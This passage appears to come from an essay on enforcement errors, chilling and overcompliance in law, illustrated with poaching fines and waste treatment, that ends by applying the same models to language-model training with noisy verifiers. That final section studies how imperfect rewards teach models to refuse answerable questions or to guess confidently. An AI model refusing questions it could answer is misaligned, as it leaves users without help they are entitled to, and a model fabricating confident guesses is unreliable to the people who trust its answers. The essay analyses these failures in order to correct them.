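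### Where the threshold should be

If the fine and the patrols are fixed, Kaplow's condition for the best threshold is

fH(bH)(h − bH) = γP′B fB(bB)bB.

Here bH and bB are the values at which people are just willing to commit the harmful and harmless acts, and they equal the expected fines for those acts. The left side, the benefit of relaxing the threshold slightly, is the number of people on the verge of giving up the harmful act multiplied by what society gains when one of them does. The right side is the chilling cost, which depends on how many innocent people are on the verge of giving up the harmless act and how much they would lose.

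For the lake with a $1,250 fine, the condition gives the third row of the table. A poacher expects to pay $67, so deterring one more would save $33. A lawful angler expects to pay $2.62, and relaxing the threshold raises his chance of a fine 0.13 times as fast as it raises the poacher's. But there are 100 lawful trips for each poaching trip, so the right side of the condition also comes to about 33.

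Older models ignored chilling and have a much simpler condition for the best threshold. Kaplow's *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior* shows that if people decide only whether to violate, and can be punished even if they don't, the best threshold maximises pH − pB, which is J. That threshold doesn't depend on the harm done by the offence or the number of innocent people. For the lake's bell curves, J is greatest halfway between the two averages, where the wardens would fine 86 percent of poachers and 14 percent of lawful anglers. With a $1,250 fine, that threshold would cost about $81,000 a season, nearly all of it from lawful trips that anglers gave up.

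The best threshold also has little to do with the standard in American civil courts, where the defendant loses if he is more likely than not to be liable. That standard depends on how many guilty and innocent people come before the court, while Kaplow's condition depends on how many people would change their behaviour if the threshold moved. He shows that someone whose case only just meets the best threshold could have almost any probability of being guilty.

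On the lake that probability is about 5 percent. About 85 percent of the anglers fined under the best threshold for a $1,250 fine are innocent, because lawful trips are so common. A more-likely-than-not rule would fine only 13 percent of the poachers checked and would raise the season's loss to nearly $18,000. Many people would still object to a policy under which most of those fined had done nothing wrong. The model does not treat wrongful fines as a loss in themselves, because a fine only transfers money. It counts the lawful fishing that fear of a fine prevents. This is a serious limitation where a wrongful penalty also carries disgrace, or where people care about fairness for its own sake.

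### Stricter proof and more innocent people punished

A stricter threshold makes each innocent person who is examined less likely to suffer a penalty. It can still increase the number of innocent people punished, because some who had given up the activity come back to it. Kaplow finds that this happens if and only if

bB fB(bB) > 1 − FB(bB),

where 1 − FB(bB) is the share of harmless opportunities that people still take. In other words, a 1 percent fall in the expected wrongful penalty has to increase lawful activity by more than 1 percent. If trips vary evenly in value, as on the lake, the condition holds only when fear has already stopped more than half of the lawful trips.

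The condition is easier to meet when most people value the activity about equally. Suppose every lawful trip is worth between $11.50 and $12.40. An expected fine of $12.50 keeps all the lawful anglers at home, so the wardens never fine an innocent person. If the authorities raise the threshold until the expected fine is $11, all 100,000 trips take place and the wardens wrongly fine about 880 anglers. An angler whose score only just meets the stricter threshold may well be innocent, whereas everyone fined under the old one was a poacher. Yet the lawful anglers are better off, because each trip is worth more to them than the expected fine. The number of wrongful penalties is therefore a poor measure of the damage they do, since it can be lowest when fear of a fine keeps all the lawful anglers at home.

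The explanation is different when a harmful act triggers each investigation, as with most murders and car thefts. Suppose the wardens stop patrolling and investigate only when someone finds the remains of a protected trout. A lawful angler is then at risk only if somebody has poached. If there are 200 investigations a season and 5 percent end with a fine for the wrong person, the wardens punish 10 innocent anglers. A stricter threshold might reduce that rate to 4 percent but encourage enough poaching to raise the number of investigations to 300. The wardens would then punish 12 innocent anglers. In this case the lawful anglers as a group are worse off, because the extra wrongful fines come from extra poaching and not from lawful anglers returning to the lake.

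### Patrols, investigations and audits

Deterring a poaching trip is worth more under investigation than under patrols (which Kaplow calls monitoring), because it saves the cost of an inquiry and spares lawful anglers the risk of one. It may be worth deterring some trips whose value to the poacher exceeds the harm, which is never worthwhile in the monitoring model. But Kaplow warns against concluding that investigators should require less evidence than patrols do, because the two methods suit different offences and differ in which innocent people are mistaken for offenders.

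The case for severe but rare penalties is weaker when some of the punished are innocent. Suppose the authorities halve the investigators' budget, which halves the chance of catching a poacher but reduces the chance of accusing a lawful angler by only a fifth. Doubling the fine then restores the poacher's expected fine but raises the lawful angler's by 60 percent. The original argument for such penalties depends on enforcement cuts protecting the innocent as much as the guilty, which they don't if the work that was cut went mainly into finding the right person. Raising the fine and the evidence threshold together reduces chilling if stronger evidence always points more strongly to guilt, but it can fail otherwise.

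Auditing, in which officials examine a set share of all activity, affects behaviour in the same way as patrols, but its cost rises with the amount of activity. A patrol costs about the same whether the lake is busy or quiet, but if each audit costs $30 and the authorities audit one trip in ten, every trip costs the public $3 on average. A lawful trip worth $2 to the angler is then a net loss to society, and fear of a wrongful fine does some good by preventing it. This limits how far the fine and the threshold should rise. Moving from a $2,500 fine to a $5,000 fine brings back lawful trips worth between $0.76 and $2.18, all less than the $3 cost of auditing. Kaplow adds that patrols have a similar cost whenever they stop someone, because a court then has to hear the case.

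### When milder penalties make sense

The lake's authorities can raise the fine safely because its anglers are risk neutral, its wardens can adjust the threshold, and the evidence against an innocent angler rarely looks like strong proof of guilt. Each of these assumptions can be false.

The authorities may be unable to change the threshold. Criminal courts apply the same standard of proof to large and small fines, and some devices show only a red or a green light. The authorities could still reduce chilling by checking fewer people, but they may have other reasons for the checks. If wardens also patrol the lake to catch drunk boaters, cutting patrols to relieve lawful anglers would lead to more drunk boating. The authorities can then adjust only the fine for poaching, and the formula for s* applies.

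Risk aversion, which Polinsky and Shavell gave as a reason for lower fines, matters most when the threshold is fixed. Block and Sidak (1980), in *The Cost of Antitrust Deterrence: Why Not Hang a Price Fixer Now and Then?*, discuss rare and extreme penalties for companies that fix prices. They reject several common objections to such penalties. They dismiss the risk that price fixers bear, for example, because society does not want to encourage price fixing. The only objection they accept is judicial error, because it exposes companies whose conduct was efficient to the same penalties.

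Risk aversion is a weaker objection when the threshold rises with the fine. When the lake's fine doubles to $2,500, a lawful angler's chance of having to pay it falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,140 per trip. He is better off unless losing $2,500 is more than 11 times as bad for him as losing $1,250. However, each further doubling reduces his chance of a fine by a smaller factor, about six from $2,500 to $5,000 and less than five from $5,000 to $10,000. A large enough fine would cost him his boat or his house, which could easily be five times as bad for him as losing half as much money. People who dislike risk may therefore prefer a moderately high fine with strong proof to either extreme.

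Raising the threshold does little for innocent companies when the evidence against them looks as strong as the evidence against real conspirators. In one of Block and Sidak's examples, companies submit identical sealed bids for a standard product. A court might take these bids as proof of collusion, although efficient companies selling the same product can arrive at the same price independently.

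In the lake example, the equivalent would be a laboratory that sometimes swaps samples. Suppose a swap gives one lawful angler in 20 the same evidence as a poacher, and the wardens make no other mistakes. If a poacher's expected fine is $100, a lawful angler's is at least $5, however strict the threshold is. Under the formula for s*, the authorities should reduce a poacher's expected fine to $80, which reduces a lawful angler's to $4. They can do this with a smaller fine, fewer checks or a stricter threshold. All three have the same effect on behaviour, so a stricter threshold no longer has an advantage over the other two.

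The real remedy for this kind of error is better evidence, such as a second sample that the laboratory stores separately. Kaplow values an improvement in accuracy by adding the gain in deterrence to the reduction in chilling, and the same method works here. Even with the expected fines at their best levels, swapped samples cost $5,000 a season, $4,000 in abandoned lawful fishing and $1,000 in net harm from extra poaching. A second sample that prevented every swap would therefore be worth up to $5,000 a season.

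Courts may also respond to the size of the penalty. Andreoni (1991), in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines*, argues that when a court has to be sure beyond reasonable doubt, a higher penalty makes conviction less likely. If every offence carried the highest possible penalty, convictions might become so rare that crime increased, so he concludes that fines should rise with the seriousness of the offence.

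Andreoni's jurors do roughly what Kaplow recommends, since they ask for more proof when the penalty is higher, but nobody controls how much more they ask for. When the fine on the lake doubles to $2,500, deterrence stays the same if the share of poachers convicted falls from 80 percent to 40 percent. If it falls to 30 percent, a poacher's expected fine drops to $75 and poaching increases. The policy therefore depends on conviction rates falling no faster than the fine rises. If they fall faster, a lower fine would deter more people.

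### When punishment itself is costly

Unlike a fine, prison uses up resources, and nobody gains what the prisoner loses. Rizzolli and Saraceno (2011), in *Better that ten guilty persons escape*, argue that this justifies a stricter standard of proof in criminal cases, without assuming that wrongful convictions are morally worse than wrongful acquittals.

In the model, each person decides whether to commit a crime, and the police bring the same share of honest people and criminals to court. The total cost to society is the harm from crime plus the costs of punishing criminals and innocent people. If punishment were free, the best threshold would be the one that maximises J, because it deters the most crime. When punishment is costly, the best threshold is always stricter.

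This is because J hardly changes near its maximum, so a slightly stricter threshold reduces deterrence very little and avoids many punishments. With the lake's bell curves, J peaks at about 0.71, when the court convicts 86 percent of the guilty and 14 percent of the innocent. A stricter threshold that lowers these rates to 80 percent and 10 percent reduces J only to 0.70. Deterrence falls by less than 2 percent, while the risk of conviction for an innocent person in court falls by almost a third. The authorities also save the cost of punishing some guilty people.

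How much stricter the threshold should be depends on how the cost of punishment compares with the harm from the crime. Rizzolli and Saraceno use this to explain why the state can impose an administrative fine on weaker evidence than it needs for a prison sentence. But the result also implies that if two crimes carry the same sentence, courts should convict on weaker evidence for the more harmful one, a conclusion few defenders of the reasonable-doubt standard would welcome. The weaker standard follows because deterring the more harmful crime is worth more.

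Kaplow doubts that the cost of punishment is always a reason to require stronger proof. A higher threshold reduces the chance of punishment for each person in court, but it also encourages more people to commit harmful acts and more to return to harmless ones, which increases the number who might be punished. The total amount of punishment can therefore go up or down, so its cost can be a reason for either a stricter or a looser threshold. He says the same about any extra moral harm in punishing the innocent, whereas Rizzolli and Saraceno think such harm strengthens their case.

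The disagreement comes mostly from different assumptions about who is at risk of being examined. In Rizzolli and Saraceno's model, people have no harmless activity to give up, so honest people face the same chance of arrest whatever they do. Their argument also starts from the threshold that deters the most crime, where a small change has almost no effect on how many people offend. Under those conditions, stricter proof must reduce the amount of punishment, at least at first. In Kaplow's model, people can avoid the risk by staying at home. If the 880 wrongly fined anglers in the earlier example had gone to prison instead, the stricter threshold would have increased the number of people imprisoned. Kaplow's objection is therefore strongest for activities that many innocent people have abandoned out of fear, and weak for offences like burglary, where most innocent people at risk have no particular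 activity to give up.

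## Taking too much care to avoid being wrongly found at fault

The anglers on the lake could only go fishing or stay at home, but a business that fears a wrongful fine can also stay open and take more care than the rule requires. In *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Calfee and Craswell (1985) worked out when businesses do this. They published the journal version as *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986).

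One of their examples is a railway whose engines throw sparks that set fire to neighbouring fields. The railway can reduce the risk by running fewer trains or buying better spark arresters. It pays for all the fire damage if a court decides it took too little care, and nothing otherwise. It has to choose its precautions before it knows how much care the court will demand.

Suppose the railway already takes the right amount of care. Fires do $1,000 of damage a month, spending another $10 on care would prevent $10 of damage, and the chance of liability is 50 percent. The extra care saves the railway only $5 in damages on average, because half the time it would not have had to pay for the fires. This gives it a reason to take too little care. But more care also makes the railway less likely to be held liable. If the extra $10 lowers the chance of liability by one percentage point, it saves the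 railway about another $10 on the $1,000 at stake. The total saving is then about $15, so the railway takes too much care. If the chance falls by only a fifth of a point, the total saving is about $7, and the railway takes too little.

In symbols, let r be the risk the railway creates, L(r) the expected fire damage and F(r) the chance of liability, with primes for rates of change. Starting from the right level of risk, r*, a little more risk changes the railway's expected profit at the rate

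[1 − F(r*)]L′(r*) − F′(r*)L(r*).

The first term is the extra damage the railway expects not to pay for. The second is the increase in its chance of paying for everything. If the total is negative, the railway takes too much care.

Errors that are equally likely in either direction do not cancel out. Calfee and Craswell consider a case where every accident does the same damage and the standards courts apply are spread evenly around the right one. People still take too much care unless the right level of risk is close to zero. Earlier writers had assumed that only biased errors would affect behaviour. People who dislike risk have an even stronger reason to take too much care.

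The second term exists because a railway that falls slightly short of the required care pays for every fire, including those that would have happened anyway. Schwartz describes an objection by the legal scholar Marcel Kahan, who imagines a cricket ground that needs a ten-foot fence but where every court wrongly requires eleven feet. If the owner pays only for injuries that the missing foot would have prevented, he still builds ten feet, because the eleventh would cost more than those injuries. Under that rule, errors can only lead to too little care. Schwartz finds the argument persuasive in principle, but it is much harder to tell which injuries a speeding driver would have caused at a lawful speed. Courts often ignore that question and hold the driver liable for all the injuries, which restores the incentive to be too careful.

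### How far people overshoot

A faulty measurement has the same effect as an uncertain standard. Suppose a dye works must treat its waste water each day with at least 10 litres of a neutralising agent, which costs $1 a litre. Ten litres is the right amount, since an eleventh would prevent less than $1 of damage. Every evening an inspector tests a sample to estimate how much the works used, and she fines the works $20 if her estimate is below 10. With a perfect test, the works would use exactly 10 litres.

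Her errors follow a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation, or spread, of σ litres. If the works uses x litres, its average daily cost is

x + 20Φ((10 − x)/σ),

where Φ gives the chance that the estimate falls below 10. Using more of the agent costs $1 a litre and reduces the expected fine at the rate (20/σ)φ((x − 10)/σ), where φ is the height of the bell curve. The works stops when the two are equal, which gives

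x = 10 + σ√(2 ln(20/(σ√(2π)))),

provided that this is cheaper than using none.

With a spread of 1 litre, a works that uses exactly 10 litres fails the test half the time. An eleventh litre cuts the chance of a fine from 50 percent to 16 percent, which lowers the expected fine by $6.83. The twelfth lowers it by $2.72 and the thirteenth by only 43 cents, so the works settles on about 12 litres.

| Spread of the error | Fine | Litres used | Chance of a fine | Average daily cost |
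|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20 | 10 | 0% | $10.00 |
| 1 litre | $20 | 12.0 | 2% | $12.45 |
| 5 litres | $20 | 14.8 | 17% | $18.17 |
| 8 litres | $20 | 0 | 89% | $17.89 |
| 5 litres | $100 | 20.2 | 2% | $22.27 |
| 8 litres | $100 | 24.3 | 4% | $27.99 |

With a spread of 5 litres, the works uses almost 50% more than it should and still pays a wrongful fine on one day in six. With a spread of 8 litres, each litre costs a dollar but reduces the expected fine by less than that, so the works stops treatment altogether.

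When the spread passes about 6 litres, the works drops abruptly from 14.5 litres to none. It never chooses an intermediate amount such as 8 litres, because each additional litre up to the standard reduces the chance of a fine by more than the one before. If it is worth going as far as 8, it is worth going past 10. A works might stop somewhere in between if each litre cost it more than the last.

A heavier fine increases the excess. When the spread is 5 litres, raising the fine from $20 to $100 roughly doubles the excess, from 4.8 litres to 10.2. When the spread is 8 litres, the same increase ends the neglect, but the works then uses more than twice the right amount. No fine in between gets the amount right. With a spread of 5 litres, the works uses nothing if the fine is below about $18 and more than 14 litres if it is higher.

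Some evidence supports this pattern. *Behavior Under Vague Standards* (Hoeppner and Lyhs, 2016) reports a laboratory experiment in which small amounts of uncertainty about a standard led to too much compliance and larger amounts to too little. *Enforcement and over-compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2007) found that many American plants already discharging less than the legal limit into water cut their pollution further when regulators issued fines, even when the fines fell on other plants. According to Resources' *Improving Clean Water Act Enforcement*, one reason is that plants keep a margin of safety against accidental discharges and widen it when the expected penalty rises. This supports the mechanism but doesn't show that the extra care is wasteful. Accidental discharges are real pollution, so fining plants for them isn't wrongful, and the extra reductions may be worth their cost.

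### Why multiplying damages can overshoot

Bentham's rule multiplies the penalty to make up for violations that go unpunished. *Deterrence and Damages* (Craswell, 1999) shows how this can lead people to take too much care when better conduct also lowers the chance of punishment.

A firm has a 1 percent risk of a toxic leak that would do $6 million of damage. By changing its operations, it could limit the damage to $5 million, reducing the expected harm by $10,000. If it changes nothing, it has a 25 percent chance of having to pay for a leak, so Bentham's rule suggests multiplying damages by four. The table shows how much the firm saves by making the change, depending on its chance of having to pay for a leak once it has done so.

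| Chance of paying after the change | Saving with ordinary damages | Saving with damages multiplied by four | Correct multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $2,500 | $10,000 | 4 |
| 20% | $5,000 | $20,000 | 2 |
| 10% | $10,000 | $40,000 | 1 |
| 5% | $12,500 | $50,000 | 0.8 |

The firm's saving should equal the $10,000 of harm that the change prevents. A multiplier of four achieves this only when the chance of paying stays the same. If that chance falls to 10 percent, ordinary damages are already right, and multiplying them by four would lead the firm to spend up to $40,000 on a change worth $10,000. If it falls to 5 percent, even ordinary damages are too high.

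Craswell thinks the chance of punishment usually falls as care increases. Prosecutors concentrate on the worst cases, victims with small losses are less likely to sue, and a firm that took more care is easier to defend. The traditional multiplier suits offences like speeding better, at least when a driver escapes only because no police officer was there, since an officer's presence doesn't depend on how fast the driver was going.

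Courts could calculate a separate multiplier for each firm. In the 10 percent case, a multiplier of four for a firm that made no change and ten for one that did would restore the right incentives. But the careful firm would pay $50 million for a leak and the careless one $24 million, which few people would consider fair.

For a flat fine, Calfee and Craswell derive a different rule. The fine should equal the extra harm from slightly worse conduct, divided by the extra chance of punishment it brings. If people can only comply or violate, the extra harm is h and the extra chance is Jp. The fine is then h/(Jp), the formula for correcting dilution, so the two models follow the same principle. But when people can vary their care, a small improvement may greatly reduce the chance of punishment, and then a much lower fine is enough.

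### Remedies and their limits

One remedy is to relax the standard. If the inspector's spread is 5 litres and she fines the works only when her estimate is below 5.2 litres, the works uses 10 litres. But she has to know how large her errors are, and with a spread of 8 litres no standard would persuade the works to use anything while the fine is $20. In court, a judge would have to change the jury instructions, and Calfee and Craswell warn that little is known about how such changes affect verdicts.

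A safe harbour is conduct that guarantees freedom from penalty, which makes compliance a complete defence again. The authorities might exempt any dye works with a sealed pump whose counter shows 10 litres a day. The works would then use 10 litres whether the fine was $20 or $100. This depends on the counter being reliable and on officials not demanding more than the rule does. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, describe cautious regulators who give advance approval mainly to proposals that easily satisfy the standard. An applicant who expects this again has a reason to do more than the standard requires.

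Penalties can also grow with the distance from the standard. Suppose the works pays $2 for each litre the estimate falls short, with no fixed fine. At 10 litres, half of the estimates fall short, so another litre saves $2 half the time, or $1 on average, which is what the litre costs. The works therefore uses exactly 10 litres, even with the 8-litre spread that made it give up under the flat fine. Bentham's multiplier is correct here, as Calfee and Craswell show for penalties that start from zero at the standard. A small shortfall brings only a small penalty, so the works gains little by making sure to avoid one.

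The penalty rate still has to be right. At $1 a litre the works would use nothing, and at $4 it would use 13.4 litres when the spread is 5. Graduated penalties also burden people who comply. A works that uses 10 litres pays an average of $4 a day in wrongful penalties with a spread of 5 litres and $6.40 with a spread of 8, which may be enough to close a marginal business. Baker and Raskolnikov find the same in general, because greater uncertainty makes large apparent violations more common and more expensive, while someone who appears to have done much more than the standard requires gets no reward.

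Calfee and Craswell propose paying people for exceeding the standard at the same rate as they are charged for falling short, so that the errors cancel out on average. The authorities would then have to measure everyone's compliance. This is feasible at the dye works, but courts normally see only people who have caused an accident or are suspected of a violation.

More accurate measurement addresses the cause, but a small improvement may achieve very little. If the spread falls from 5 litres to 4, the works uses 14.7 litres instead of 14.8. Each litre above the standard now does more to prevent a fine, which almost cancels the benefit of needing a smaller margin. A large improvement need not require more tests. The inspector could average her estimates over 25 days and impose a single $500 fine if the average was below 10. If her errors were independent, the spread would fall from 5 litres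 to 1, and the works would use 12.0 litres a day. Averaging would not help if her instrument always read low.

Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2024), in *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty*, argue that some error can be useful when people's costs of taking care differ. If everyone knows a single standard and courts apply it perfectly, people with quite different costs all take exactly the care it requires, although those with lower costs should take more and those with higher costs should take less. Random error leads them to take different amounts. With a spread of 1 litre, a works that pays 50 cents a litre would use 12.4 litres and one that pays $1.50 would use 11.8, whereas a perfect test would hold both at 10. The works with the lower cost rightly uses more, but the other should use less than 10 litres, and the error moves it further from that amount.

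## What changes when the penalised party is an AI model in training

The dye works chose its 12 litres by weighing the cost of the agent against the expected fine. A language model in training doesn't make this calculation, but similar formulas describe the behaviour that training produces. In reinforcement learning, software gives the model a prompt, samples several outputs, scores them, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. After thousands of rounds, the model mostly produces the kind of output that scored best on average.

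Training scores often come from a verifier, such as an answer key or a set of software tests. The verifier checks every output, so the chance of being examined is 1.

### When refusing pays better than answering

Suppose an answer earns v for being helpful, a flag for breaking the rules costs λ, and a refusal earns 0. If the verifier wrongly flags acceptable answers with probability ε, an acceptable answer earns v − λε on average. It is worth giving only if

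v > λε.

With v at 1 and ε at 2 percent, refusal wins once λ passes 50.

The penalty must also be high enough to discourage unacceptable answers. If the verifier misses these with probability m, they earn v − λ(1 − m), so λ must exceed v/(1 − m). With m at 20 percent, any penalty between 1.25 and 50 discourages unacceptable answers without discouraging acceptable ones. Such a range exists whenever ε is less than 1 − m, that is, whenever the discriminating power, J, is positive.

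That wide range is less reassuring than it looks because it depends on an average. If all the wrongful flags fall on the tenth of requests that mention drugs or weapons, ε for those requests is 20 percent, and the model does better by refusing them once λ passes 5.

Wrongful penalties cause chilling here too, because a model can refuse to answer just as an angler can stay at home. The remedies from the lake still work: the developer can reduce λ or make the verifier demand stronger evidence. The developer also sets both v and the reward for refusing, whereas the lake's authorities could not set the value of a fishing trip. If a refusal carries a penalty of c, the condition becomes v + c > λε. With λ at 60 and ε at 2 percent, any refusal penalty above 0.2 makes answering worthwhile again, while an unacceptable answer still loses 47 on average. This is another form of Png's subsidy, since rewarding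 answers and penalising refusals have the same effect on the choice between them. But when the model may not know the answer, penalising refusals gives it a reason to guess.

### How sure a model has to be

For questions with right answers, a common scheme gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining ("I don't know") and −λ for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability q earns q − λ(1 − q) on average by answering. That is positive when

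q > λ/(1 + λ),

a threshold that Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, credit to a 1970 paper by Chow.

Most tests of language models set λ at zero, so a guess can only help. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of models' confident fabrication to this scoring. It proposes stating a confidence target t with each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, which is the same threshold formula solved for the penalty. The penalty is 1 for a target of 50 percent and 9 for a target of 90 percent. The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a target of 75 percent, but the formula gives 3, and a penalty of 2 would match a target of two-thirds.

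Now suppose the verifier marks a share ε of right answers wrong, though it never accepts a wrong one. An answer passes with probability q(1 − ε), and the bar rises to

λ/[(1 + λ)(1 − ε)].

The table gives the confidence a model needs before answering pays.

| Penalty (λ) | No errors | 2% of right answers marked wrong | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 51% | 53% | 56% |
| 3 | 75% | 77% | 79% | 83% |
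| 9 | 90% | 92% | 95% | 100% |
| 19 | 95% | 97% | 100% | Never pays |
| 49 | 98% | 100% | Never pays | Never pays |

The errors hardly matter when penalties are low, but when ε is 5 percent and λ is above 19, even a model that is always right does better by abstaining.

A developer who knows the verifier's error rates can adjust the penalty for them. If the verifier rejects 5 percent of right answers, λ should be about 5.9 instead of 9 to make the model answer only when it is at least 90 percent confident. Accepting wrong answers makes guessing safer, so it requires a higher penalty. If the verifier also accepts 20 percent of wrong answers, the right penalty is 7, and if it accepts half of them, it is about 9.5. The right penalty is therefore below 9 only if, among answers at the target confidence, the verifier rejects more right answers than it accepts wrong ones. This will usually be true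 at a 90 percent target, where right answers outnumber wrong ones nine to one.

### Training without an exit option

Things are different when the model has to answer. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses a popular method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, σ.

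If an accepted answer scores 1 and a rejected one 0, good answers score 1 − ε on average and bad ones score m. The gap between them is 1 − ε − m, which is J. Subtracting the average leaves the gap unchanged, and dividing by σ turns it into J/σ. The share of bad answers, p, then changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η(J/σ)p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate. The terms in p slow the change when nearly all the answers are good or nearly all are bad, since the method learns by comparing the two.

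This is the same J as in Polinsky and Shavell's formula, with expected scores in place of expected penalties. Training eliminates bad answers when J is positive, makes no progress when J is zero, and makes bad answers predominant when J is negative.

Rad and colleagues sum this up as "rate, not fate", meaning that random errors slow learning without changing where it ends. They say training needs roughly twice as many steps when J is 0.5, though one of their equations inverts the ratio. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that the updates shrink by a factor of exactly J if the method does not divide by σ. If it does, the slowdown when J is 0.5 is more than twofold in the later stages, because errors also inflate σ. If the verifier makes 25 percent errors of each kind, learning runs at half speed when half the answers are bad, about a third of full speed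 when 10 percent are bad, and a ninth when 1 percent are.

Errors in the rewards leave the end point of training unchanged only if training has unlimited time and nothing holds the model near its original behaviour. Many developers add a term, called a KL penalty, that does hold it there. Training then stops where the rewards and the KL penalty balance, and El Mansouri and colleagues show that errors move this point to a lower accuracy. More computing power may not recover the lost accuracy either, since *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports a gap that persisted as computing power grew.

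If the model can't abstain, the severity of the penalty hardly matters. With only two possible scores, dividing by the standard deviation σ cancels any change of scale, so penalties of 1 and 100 for a bad answer lead to the same update. Severity becomes important once the model can abstain and receive a score between the two.

A verifier that rejects 5 percent of right answers and accepts no wrong ones has a J of 0.95, so a model that must answer learns at close to full speed for most of its training. If the model can abstain and the penalty λ is 30, the same verifier gives a right answer an average reward of 0.95 − 1.5, or −0.55, so training pushes even an always-right model towards abstaining.

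Training can also make a model abstain more often than the abstention rule recommends, even when the verifier makes no errors. Che and colleagues point out that a model's readiness to answer one question is tied to its readiness to answer others. Suppose λ is 9 and the model is 95 percent sure on half of the questions and 50 percent sure on the rest. Answering earns 0.5 per question on the first half and loses 4 on the second, so the model should answer only the first half. But answering everything loses 1.75 per question on average, so the early updates may reduce the model's readiness to answer anything. As answers become rare, the updates that could restore the worthwhile ones shrink, and so does the pull of the KL anchor. Meanwhile, average reward rises towards zero, which looks like progress. The paper's proof does not cover ordinary transformers, the usual design for language models,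 but the paper reports the effect in experiments on real language models.

### Corrected rewards

A developer can also adjust the rewards for the verifier's known error rates. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) adapted this idea from research on mislabelled data. If a good answer should earn 1 and a bad one 0, the corrected reward is (1 − m)/J for an accepted answer and −m/J for a rejected one. With ε at 10 percent and m at 20 percent, these rewards are 1.14 and −0.29. Good answers then earn 1 on average and bad ones earn 0. The corrected schedule for the food stalls used the same arithmetic.

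The method also works for the always-right model that faced a penalty of 30. It keeps the penalty at 30 and raises the reward for an accepted answer from 1 to about 2.63, so a right answer again earns 1 on average.

The drawback is higher variance. A right answer now gets a reward of 2.63 in 19 cases out of 20 and loses 30 in the other, for an average of 1 and a standard deviation of about 7. Training would need about 50 such answers to reduce the typical error in their average to 1. Wang and colleagues' upper limit on the extra data needed grows in proportion to 1/J², so it is four times as high when J is 0.5 as when J is 1, and 25 times as high when J is 0.2.

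In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer language-model developers two versions of the correction. The backward correction inverts both error rates, as above. The forward correction reweights the updates so that they point in the right direction on average, and it needs only the wrongful-penalty rate. They estimate that rate during training through an appeals process, in which a small language model re-examines rejected answers. The forward correction was more stable when errors were frequent.

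If there were only two scores, dividing by σ would undo a backward correction, so El Mansouri and colleagues replace σ with an estimate of its error-free value. With abstention, the correction changes two of the three scores and leaves the zero unchanged, so dividing by σ can't completely cancel the correction.

This analysis assumes that the verifier rejects right answers at random. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) distinguish random errors from systematic ones, which depend on some feature of the output, such as its format. Suppose the 5 percent error rate comes entirely from one-tenth of the questions, where the verifier rejects half of the right answers. Even with the corrected reward of 2.63, a right answer to one of these questions loses almost 14 on average, so the model still learns to abstain. On the other nine-tenths, where the verifier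 makes no errors, the extra reward is unwarranted and lowers the confidence needed to answer from 97 percent to 92. Gupta and Joshi describe a case where the forward correction failed even with the true error rates, because the faulty answer key repeated the model's mistakes.

### Where the comparison with people breaks down

People respond to penalties they expect, so a driver may slow down because of a fine that nobody he knows has ever paid. Training requires neither fear nor foresight, and Rad and colleagues compare it to natural selection because outputs that score above average become more common. A penalty in training therefore has no effect until a sampled output incurs it. If the verifier wrongly flags one acceptable answer in 10,000 and training samples 5,000 such answers, there is about a 61 percent chance that none is flagged, in which case the size of λ makes no difference.

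Becker's argument for rare, severe penalties carries over badly to AI training. In a GRPO group where seven answers earn 1 and the eighth incurs a penalty of λ, that answer gets the same adjusted score whether λ is 1 or 1,000. A higher penalty can't make up for fewer checks in such a group. Che and colleagues find the same effect in groups with one answer and seven refusals. Once answers are that rare, training behaves as if λ were 1 and favours answering at any confidence above 50 percent, whatever threshold the developer intended.

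When a confidence target is written into the prompt, the model needs something like foresight, because it has to act on a penalty it has only read about. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) found that leading models of the time hardly ever abstained, even when the prompt warned of a penalty of 100.

Caution also spreads differently in a model, because its training determines which questions it treats alike, whereas the anglers knew which trips put them at risk. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with another language model as the judge. An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0 and an abstention 0.5, which is equivalent to λ = 1. The 750 training questions included 12 about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that the model answered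 correctly, but the judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the model refused to name 98 percent of the other former-state capitals it had known, none of which had appeared in training. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it named 94 percent of the refused capitals correctly, which shows that it had not forgotten most of them.

The abstention formula predicts refusal when a verifier rejects 11 right answers in 12, but a milder version of the experiment is harder to explain. When the researchers set the verdicts by hand and rejected only four of the 12, the model refused 85 percent of questions about new former-state capitals, compared with 31 percent when they rejected none. A model sure of its answers should have kept answering, since eight passes in 12 is well above the threshold of one half. But the model had also got five other former-state capitals wrong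 in training. If the grader rejected those as well, only eight of 17 answers passed, just under half, and refusing was the better policy for the category as a whole. The formula may therefore hold for categories but not for individual questions, and it doesn't specify where a category ends.

Mistakes of this kind are hard to undo because a model in training learns only from the outputs it samples, whereas an angler who stays at home can still hear from a neighbour that the wardens have become more careful. If a model answers a type of question only once in 1,000 attempts and otherwise refuses, fewer than one in 100 groups of eight attempts will contain an answer. When every output in a group is a refusal, the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from them, so repairing the verifier at that point would do little good.

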